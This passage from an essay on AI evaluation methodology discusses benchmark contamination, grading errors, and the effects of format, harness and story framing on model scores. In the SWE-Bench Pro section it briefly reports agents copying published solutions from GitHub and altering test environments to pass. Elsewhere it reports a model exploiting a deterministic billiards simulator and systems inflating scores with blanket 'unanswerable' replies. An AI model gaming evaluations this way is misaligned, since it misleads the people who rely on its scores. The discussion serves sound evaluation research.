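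A more direct test would be to train two capable models that differ only in the text about AI in their training data, then compare their self-descriptions and their actions with tools. If only the self-descriptions differed, that text would be making the self-descriptions less accurate.

### Remembered software repairs

Tests of what models do can also be contaminated if they are based on public software. SWE-bench Verified draws its 500 repair tasks from open-source projects. An agent passes a task if its repair makes a set of hidden tests succeed, but the original repairs are public. OpenAI released this version in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company stopped because models had seen some of the solutions in training and many tests rejected correct repairs.

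To check what the models had memorized, the company had GPT-5 ask versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. GPT-5 had the original repair, so a separate judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced the original repair or exact details of the task description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the task's ID.

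This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model remembered, and a model that recites a repair under persistent questioning might not use it in an ordinary attempt. Memory seems to have helped in at least one case, where the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the task description did not explicitly ask for. While working on the repair, GPT-5.2 recalled that the developers had added this setting in about version 4.1 of the software.

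Memorization could also strengthen the correlation between question tests and acting tests. A model that retains more of its training data may recall more science answers and more software repairs, which would raise its scores on both kinds of test. The leaderboard studies did not separate this effect from ability.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) looked for copied solutions in tasks that involved writing software tests or refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. It compared the lines added by agents' successful solutions with those added by the reference solutions, using Jaccard similarity, the measure from KAware. For refactoring, the average similarity was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. For writing tests, it was between 0.08 and 0.11.

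The team takes the refactoring figures to mean that the agents shared between a third and half of their lines with the reference solution. The actual share is larger, because the denominator includes the unshared lines of both solutions. If the solutions are equally long and J is the similarity,

share of lines in common = 2J / (1 + J)

which gives 68% for Opus 4.6 and 52% for GPT-5.4. This much overlap need not come from memory. Refactoring often moves existing code, and 64% of the tasks specify how other code must call the new version, so two engineers working separately would also write many of the same lines. The results for writing tests are more reassuring, because there are many ways to write a test and a copied one would stand out.

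The comparison makes widespread copying unlikely, but a few copied solutions might not show up in the averages. An agent could also remember the idea behind a solution and write different code.

### Looking up answers and grading errors

An agent with web access may look up a published repair instead of remembering it. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) revised a harder benchmark of 731 software tasks. Early in the revision, they found that a leading model had copied the published repair from the code-sharing site GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those 351 tasks. Copying could therefore have raised its score by as much as 114 tasks, or 16 percentage points.

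Some of those 114 may reflect ordinary variation between runs, but probably not many. Dan and colleagues cite a separate revision of the same benchmark in which blocking such leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes. In the revised version, the agent has no web access while it works. Some agents also tried to pass by altering the test environment, so the team now grades each repair in a fresh copy.

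Models look up solutions more often in some studies than in others. Raghavendra and colleagues found attempts to do so in only four of 210 trials, and all four trials still failed.

Most of the revision concerned grading errors. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, for a total of 480 out of 731.

| Problem | Tasks repaired or removed | Likely effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading software or environment | 247 | too low |
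| Tests required something the instructions left out | 141 | too low |
| Instructions contradicted the tests | 15 | too low |
| Tests missed part of the task | 34 | too high |
| Instructions gave away the solution | 22 | too high |
| Other | 21 | unclear |

The total overstates how many tasks were seriously broken. In 223 cases, the team changed only the grading files, for example to make a script run a few relevant tests instead of a whole project's, and such changes need not alter any result. Another 15 edits did not fix a defect. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimated that about 30% of the original tasks were broken. OpenAI had recommended this benchmark as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified and now withdrew the recommendation.

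SWE-bench Verified had similar faults. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious problems in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark.

Grading errors can make a model look more overconfident than it is. Kaddour and colleagues took their 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where GPT-5.2-Codex forecast 70% success before the work and achieved 35%. If 30 of those tasks rejected every correct repair, the model would have solved 35 of the other 70, or 50%, and its forecast would be 20 points too high instead of 35. This is a generous assumption, since some broken tasks accept wrong repairs. The same adjustment would raise Gemini 3 Pro's success rate only from 22% to 31%, still far below its forecast of 99%.

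Some grading errors also favor agents that remember the original repair. If the tests require a detail that the instructions omit, such an agent can supply it, while an equally skilled agent without that memory will probably fail. Completing the instructions removes this advantage, but agents can still remember the repairs. The original repairs were public before developers trained the models in the study, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their rules only stop agents from looking repairs up. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, and some of those successes may depend on memory.

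### Tests made from a model's own run

A tester can avoid memorised answers by generating a new test each time. An agent can't just repeat a known series of moves when the layout or events have changed. *EMemBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) generates the questions as well. An agent plays one of 15 text adventures or a visual survival game called Crafter while a program records every step. The program then fills in question templates and calculates the answers from the record, producing about 80 questions per run. A question might be how many wooden swords the agent had at step 120, or what caused its death. The answers depend on what the agent did, so they can't already be in its training data or on a website.

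These questions ask a model about its own past actions, so a program can check the answers, which is unusual for self-descriptions. They are hard for current systems, and the best result was 51.9% in the text games and 43.8% in Crafter. Some of the systems had the record of the run in their prompt, so their correct answers may come from searching a long text rather than from any special knowledge of themselves.

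Generated questions make it harder to compare agents, because each agent gets a different set. Longer runs also tend to produce harder questions. Systems that used the memory tool Mem0 averaged 44% on runs of under 200 steps and 29% on runs that reached the 200-step limit, so an agent that dies early may get an easier test. The team can restrict the questions to a fixed number of steps, or give every system the same questions about the same recorded run. But the team has published those recordings and questions, so they could end up in future training data.

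Crafter generates its maps from random seeds, and the team used the same five seeds in all its experiments. A developer could train a model on those five maps, so a new test needs new seeds. The text games already existed, so models may have been trained on guides to them.

The question templates would still be familiar even with new seeds and games. There are 39 for text games and 37 for Crafter, not counting trick questions, and the code that fills them in is public. A developer could use it to generate any number of practice questions. A model trained on them could learn a routine for finding the longest series of identical moves, for example, without getting better at remembering events in general. Rewording the questions would not help much, because the model would still need the same routine.

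A system can raise part of its score by often replying that a question is unanswerable. With Mem0, GPT-5.1 got 92.1% on trick questions, many of which have no answer, but only 8.7% on questions that require combining several facts, which is the pattern this habit would produce. Li, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces contamination but doesn't eliminate it. To measure what remains, a tester could keep some templates secret and check whether models do worse on those than on public templates of similar difficulty.

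## Experiments that change only the wording or the interface

A model's score depends partly on how the tester presents the problem and collects the response, even when no model has seen the problem before. Both change when the tester switches from asking a question to setting a task, so the effect of the format can look like a gap between what a model says and what it does, or it can cancel out a real gap.

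Suppose a tester gives a model the same 100 problems in four formats.

| Format | Problems passed |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice question | 80 |
| Question with a free answer | 60 |
| Acting with coarse commands | 40 |
| Acting with precise commands | 75 |

A tester who used only the first and third formats would report that the model knows far more than it can do, while one who used only the second and fourth would report the opposite. Using all four shows that format alone changes the question score by 20 points and the acting score by 35. Testers therefore need to vary the format within each kind of test while keeping the problem fixed.

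Adding or removing a single answer option can change the result. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares the values that 24 models endorse in the abstract with the values they favour in concrete scenarios. The two rankings agreed much better when models could stay neutral in the abstract questions but had to pick a side in the scenarios. When models could also stay neutral in the scenarios, many answered that it depends or that they had no preference, and the correlation fell to about zero or below. Part of the better agreement came from dropping comparisons on which a model had no clear preference, so the result covers fewer of the model's values. In the scenarios, models also only wrote down a choice rather than acting on it.

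Tests of sycophancy can be just as sensitive. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a Claude Opus model and a Mistral model each had scores that differed by more than 30 percentage points between the multiple-choice and open-ended versions, while GPT-5.2's score hardly changed. But a fixed rule marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the differences may not be due entirely to the format.

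### Grammar in probabilities and in answers

The comparison is cleaner for grammar, because a language model assigns a probability to any sentence without an instruction. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, made the comparison Millière and Rathkopf describe, between probabilities and answers, for 121,305 pairs of correct and incorrect sentences in 101 languages. They subtracted the accuracy of the answers from the accuracy of the probabilities. The table gives this gap for Google's Gemma 3 models in the seven languages with the most text online.

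| Gemma 3 version | 1 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.473 | 0.070 |
| After training as an assistant | 0.228 | 0.038 |

When asked, the small base model did little better than guessing, which would give 50%. Its answers were right at most 52.7% of the time, since accuracy cannot exceed 1 and the gap was 0.473. Its probabilities, though, were nearly always right. A tester who only asked questions would have concluded that the model knew no grammar. The gap was much smaller in the large model, which fits Hu and Frank's finding that auxiliary demands hurt small models most.

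A smaller gap doesn't always mean better answers. Training as an assistant reduced the largest Gemma 3 model's average gap across all 101 languages from 11.0 to 5.4 points, but 4.7 points of that change came from less accurate probabilities and only 0.9 from more accurate answers. In the largest Gemma 4 model, this training lowered the accuracy of the answers from 84.4% to 82.3% and the accuracy of the probability comparisons from 85.6% to 76.1%, which made the gap negative.

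That drop in the probabilities may be partly a format effect. Chen and Jumelet gave the sentences to the base models as plain text but gave them to the assistants inside a chat template, with the markers that normally separate a user's message from a reply. A lone sentence may be less natural in that template. Wording also affected the base models' probabilities. A short cue in the language being tested, such as a statement that a German sentence follows, raised the largest base models' average accuracy from 81.9% to 84.0%.

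In the languages with the least text online, the assistants' gap was small at every size (0.035 for the smallest Gemma 3 and 0.047 for the largest). Their probabilities picked the correct sentence not far above chance, so they had little knowledge that their answers could fail to show. All the sentence pairs test agreement with the subject, and other parts of grammar could give different results.

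### Steering as part of a reasoning test

A test of what a model does can similarly hide ability if the controls are hard to use. In *A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in Animal-AI, a simulated 3D arena for experiments based on animal studies. The model controls a round agent that has to collect green and yellow balls. Some tasks also require physical reasoning, such as understanding that a ball still exists when a wall hides it, or using an object as a tool.

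Mecattaf and colleagues gave each model 40 tasks, four from each of ten levels, and had it try every task three times. In an earlier study, 59 children aged six to ten did the same tasks. The children did better than the models at every level, and clearly better at six. Mecattaf and colleagues concluded that the models may lack physical common sense that children have, but the children also had much better controls for doing the tasks.

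The models had to move the agent by writing short scripts with commands to go a number of steps or turn a number of degrees, whereas the children could act at every moment of the simulation. The agent's momentum carries it further than the script specifies, and the software rounds each turn down to a multiple of six degrees. Suppose a model correctly works out that a ball is 11 degrees to its right and 20 units away. It asks for 11 degrees and gets 6. By the time it reaches the ball, it is off course by

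20 × tan 5° ≈ 1.7 units

which is more than the agent's own width of one unit. The models did often miss a ball narrowly and then have to turn back for it.

The models also received only one image per turn, taken after the whole script had run. A model that rotated the agent by 180 degrees would not see a ball it passed at 90 degrees, though a child making the same movement would have seen it. In the results, this looks like a failure to search properly.

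Each attempt by a model ended after 30 scripts, while the children had only the arena's time limit. Every correction after a near miss used up a script, so poor steering left fewer chances to solve the rest of the task. The script limit hurt the models most in arenas with several balls. The models also started each task afresh, while the children could learn from one arena to the next.

The first level helps to show how much these obstacles matter, because it requires little more than moving towards food. The children were clearly ahead on it too, so at least part of their lead did not come from the harder kinds of physical reasoning. The team suggested letting models control the agent frame by frame, or training them on simple navigation first. Either change would have shown how much scores on the same 40 tasks rise when steering is easier.

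The study included no matched questions about where a hidden ball was or which route would reach it, so the low scores are not evidence of a gap between what the models knew and what they did.

### Simpler controls

*DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2025) simplified the controls in six physics simulators and games and tested 17 models. In one puzzle, the player adds a ball to a scene to set off a chain of collisions. The model chose one of 25 squares and one of five sizes for the ball, giving 125 possible moves, instead of specifying exact coordinates. In a billiards game, it chose one of three speeds and one of nine kinds of spin. In most of the games, *DeepPHY* also labelled the important objects or drew a grid over the picture.

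The collision puzzle remained very hard. Even the best models generally solved under 4% of the tasks on the first attempt, and none solved more than 23.1% within ten attempts. Poor steering can't explain these results, though a model still has to read positions from a picture to choose a square.

Simple controls can also let a model succeed without the skill the test is meant to measure. GPT-4o-mini won all its billiards tasks, while random moves won 48% and the larger GPT-4o won 34.5%. GPT-4o-mini won by repeatedly hitting the ball as hard as possible straight at a pocket. The simulator was deterministic, so a shot that worked once would always work. Xu and colleagues call the perfect score misleading.

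They also compared a prompt that required the model only to choose an action with one that also required it to predict what the action would do. Requiring predictions raised scores slightly in some of the simpler puzzles but often lowered them in harder ones. The team concludes that models can describe a physical outcome correctly but can't use the description to control what happens.

Their main example doesn't quite support this. Claude Sonnet 4 had to move a robotic arm to a green object by setting six motors. It predicted that the arm would swing to the right and extend towards the object. On its fifth attempt it described the movement differently but chose the same settings as on its first. The text correctly describes what the arm needed to do, but if the arm went somewhere else, it was wrong about what those settings would do. The team could have tested whether the model could predict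 the arm's movements by choosing the settings themselves and asking it what would happen.

A more recent test, *PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026), tries to separate long procedures from difficult physics. Models have to run experiments in a simulator, for example to find out which of several spheres is hollow. Seven models solved between 25% and 67% of the 105 scenes. Most solved fewer than 30% of the scenes that involve a single physical concept but a long experiment. The team concludes that the models struggle mainly with experimental procedure. This is plausible, but the easy and hard scenes are different problems. Supplying the measurements for each scene and asking only for the answer would test the explanation directly.

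### One model in several harnesses

The harness also affects the scores of current models. *Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model and harness on 11 families of tasks, such as photographing documents, running a smart home and building with LEGO bricks. The table shows results for two models on two of the task families. The first row shows each model's results with its own developer's harness (Claude Code for Claude Opus 5 and Codex for GPT-5.6 Sol).

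| Harness | Opus 5, smart home | GPT-5.6 Sol, smart home | Opus 5, health data | GPT-5.6 Sol, health data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own | 93.6 | 95.2 | 63.3 | 53.3 |
| Pi | 91.2 | 92.8 | 55.6 | 58.6 |
| Hermes | 75.4 | 67.3 | 63.3 | 48.3 |
| Factory Droid | 45.1 | 60.5 | 73.3 | 60.0 |

In the smart home, Opus 5 scored more than twice as high with Claude Code as with Factory Droid, and Hermes and Factory Droid were the two worst harnesses for both models. But both models scored best with Factory Droid when inferring illnesses from health data. Each combination of model and harness had only 10 to 30 cases per task family, so the differences on health data could be due to chance, but the differences in the smart home are much larger.

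Dai and colleagues describe GPT-6 Astra as strong at planning and execution but weaker at basic judgements of space and time. This description fits its results with Codex, where its average rank among the 12 combinations was 3.5 for planning and 8.5 for tasks that depend on timing. With Pi, it ranked 8.0 for planning and 2.75 for timing, so a tester who had used only Pi would have reported nearly the reverse.

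Some failures seem to come from the models, which missed, for example, misalignments of a few millimetres between LEGO bricks even with several camera views. Others came from software, such as request errors in Pi that interrupted smart-home tasks. Words to World, like the Animal-AI study, has no matched question test to show whether the models knew what to do.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison on 139 GAIA questions that require web research or work with files. Five models attempted each question three times in each of three harnesses. In the first harness, the model alternated between reasoning and acting. In the second, the same model served as planner, actor and rater. In the third, the model wrote a plan and then carried it out.

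On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was right 56% of the time with the alternating harness and 84% with the three roles. These figures leave out attempts interrupted by a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. If those attempts count as failures, the difference falls from 28 percentage points to 14.

Even the 28 points may not be due to how the harness organises the work. The alternating harness gave the model a web browser, while the other two gave it a search tool and a text editor. Those two harnesses raised Opus 4.7's success by similar amounts in Starace's statistical model, so the tools could explain much of the improvement. The comparison is cleaner for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the same tools and no interrupted attempts whether it planned first or used the three roles. It got 86% of the harder questions right when it planned first and 75% with the three roles. On the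 easier questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst when it planned first, getting only 22.6% right.

Starace predicted before the experiment that stronger models would depend less on the harness. The prediction held for the Claude models on the easier questions once the interrupted attempts were left out, but on the harder questions Opus 4.7 was the most sensitive of the five to the harness.

The harness doesn't always matter this much. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues ran three open models in three harnesses on 642 software tasks and found that the harness mainly changed how many tokens the models used. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three.

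When the harness does matter, testing more tasks won't solve the problem. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how well different harnesses agree on the ranking of models. Their measure, which is 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.15 to 0.85 across benchmarks. They calculate the reliability of a ranking of models as

reliability = M / (M + T/t + H/h + R/(t × h))

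Here M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and harnesses. T is the variance due to some tasks suiting some models better, H is the variance due to some harnesses suiting some models better, and R is the remaining variance. The test has t tasks and h harnesses.

Suppose M = 1, T = 2, H = 1 and R = 3.3. With 50 tasks and two harnesses, the reliability is 0.64. Infinitely many tasks would raise it only to 0.67, because H/h stays at 0.5. Using four harnesses with the same 50 tasks would raise it to 0.77. In the benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues analysed, unlimited tasks of the same kind would have improved reliability by at most about 0.10.

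### The same decisions in different stories

The story around a task can change how a model acts even when the available actions stay the same. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) built three investigation games, in which the player traces a disease outbreak, repairs a computer fault or solves a theft in a mansion. Each game has four stages, and at every turn the player can read a document, talk to someone, run a test or move. Three models played 1,890 games under ten personas, such as "methodical and thorough".

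The story explained 5 to 31 times more of the variance in how often models chose reading, talking and testing than the persona did. For moving, the persona mattered slightly more than the story in one model. In all three models, the computer story led to the most reading, the disease story to the most talking and the theft story to the most testing.

Talking made up 6% of GPT-4o's actions in the computer story and 29% in the disease story. The disease story has seven characters and the computer story five, but two extra people to talk to are far too few to explain that difference. The words for the actions don't explain it either, since GPT-4o talked even more in the disease story when the team replaced them with neutral codes in a small follow-up.

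These habits often didn't help. For two of the three models, more talking in the disease story went with less success, as did more testing in the theft story. But in the computer story, more reading went with more success, so that habit may have been sensible.

The exact ratio depends on the personas. Half of them didn't point to any particular action in the game, and stronger instructions would probably have explained more of the variance. Direct orders to spend at least 60% of actions on one type changed GPT-4o's behaviour, but that type's share still varied by 17 to 27 percentage points between stories.

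This matters for self-descriptions because a claim such as "I read the documents before I ask anyone" may be true of a model in one story and false in another. A tester who checked the claim only in the computer game could find the model's self-knowledge excellent, but could reach the opposite conclusion by checking it only in the disease game.

Persona descriptions that named a concrete action led to more consistent behaviour across stories. When one persona preferred "conversation" and "discussion", GPT-4o's pattern of behaviour was somewhat similar in all three stories, with an average correlation of 0.22. The correlation fell to 0.01 after the team rewrote the persona in abstract terms. Questions about particular actions may therefore give more consistent results across settings than questions about traits, much as Kocielnik and colleagues found with their questionnaires.

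### The right meaning in the wrong language

A model can understand a request, choose the right tool and still fail because it fills in a value in the wrong language. If a user asks in Chinese for the weather in Beijing, the model may pass the city's name in Chinese characters to software that accepts only English names. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from an earlier study of such cases. When the requests were in Chinese instead of English, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5%, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%.

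Poor understanding of Chinese is unlikely to be the main reason for the errors, because all five models in the comparison made fewer in Igbo, a Nigerian language with far less text online. GPT-5's error rate was 20% in Igbo and Qwen's was 32%. Igbo uses the Latin alphabet, so a name copied from the request may be more likely to match what the software accepts.

Some software has the opposite requirement. In *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (Chauhan, Butler and colleagues, 2026), the values should be in the user's language, and a Spanish food order fails because the model translated it into English. Unless the instructions or examples make clear which rule applies, the test partly measures whether the model guesses the convention.

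Chauhan and colleagues score each request in stages, which shows where a call went wrong. They check whether the model recognised that it needed a tool, chose the right one, filled in all the required fields and used the right language, and then whether the whole call was correct. A single mark for the whole call would not distinguish a model that translated one word from one that misunderstood the order. They also found that training on correct examples removed many of the language errors, which suggests they were mostly a habit.

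A test that asked the model what the customer had ordered would probably miss the problem, because a grader could accept the answer in either language. The tests would then show a gap between knowing and doing caused by a single untranslated or mistranslated word. This would still be a real failure for a restaurant whose ordering system rejects the call, but it would not be evidence that the model had misunderstood the customer.

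The language of the tool descriptions can also affect success. In *SEATauBench* (2026), average success fell from 0.68 with all descriptions in English to 0.55 with descriptions in five languages. Most of the drop came when the second language was added. Adding languages also reduced the share of English descriptions, so the drop could be due to mixing languages, having less English, or both.

### Controls for a fair comparison

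A tester could use the Animal-AI tasks to compare answering and acting fairly by adding the missing versions. In one version of the question test, the tester could show a model the picture it would see in the arena, list three short scripts and ask which would reach the ball. In another, the tester could draw three routes on the picture instead, so that the model wouldn't need to understand the scripts' commands. For the acting test, the model could use scripts in one version and control the agent frame by frame in another.

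The tester could then compare the gap between answering and acting with the gap between formats of the same kind. In the invented example at the start of this section, the two question formats average 70 and the two acting formats average 57.5. That 12.5-point gap is smaller than the gap between the two question formats or between the two acting formats, so it would be weak evidence that the model knows more than it can do.

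Steering needs a separate test that keeps the same commands and limits but puts the ball in plain view with nothing in the way. If a model reaches only 60% of those balls, its failures with hidden balls can't all be due to poor reasoning. Children or adults should also try the tasks with scripts, one image per turn and a limit of 30, because comparing them with models is fair only if they and the models have the same controls.

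Testers should use more than one harness and give each the same tools and budget. They should report interrupted runs separately, because counting them as failures halved the harness effect for Opus 4.7. A company that has already chosen its harness can test with only that one, as long as it treats the result as a score for the whole system.

Wording needs similar care. The tester could put each problem in several stories, much as Slater and colleagues placed every goal in five settings. Both kinds of test should allow neutral answers, or neither should. The instructions should state any rule about the language or form of a value. The tester should ask questions and set tasks in separate conversations, so that a model's answers can't influence what it does next.

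Testing what a model does therefore takes many runs. Forty tasks with two kinds of control, two harnesses and three attempts each come to 480 runs per model, while asking about the same tasks in two question formats, with three attempts each, takes only 240 short replies. A tester who can't do that many runs should usually cut some tasks before cutting the second harness, because with only one harness the tester can't tell how much of the score is due to the model.
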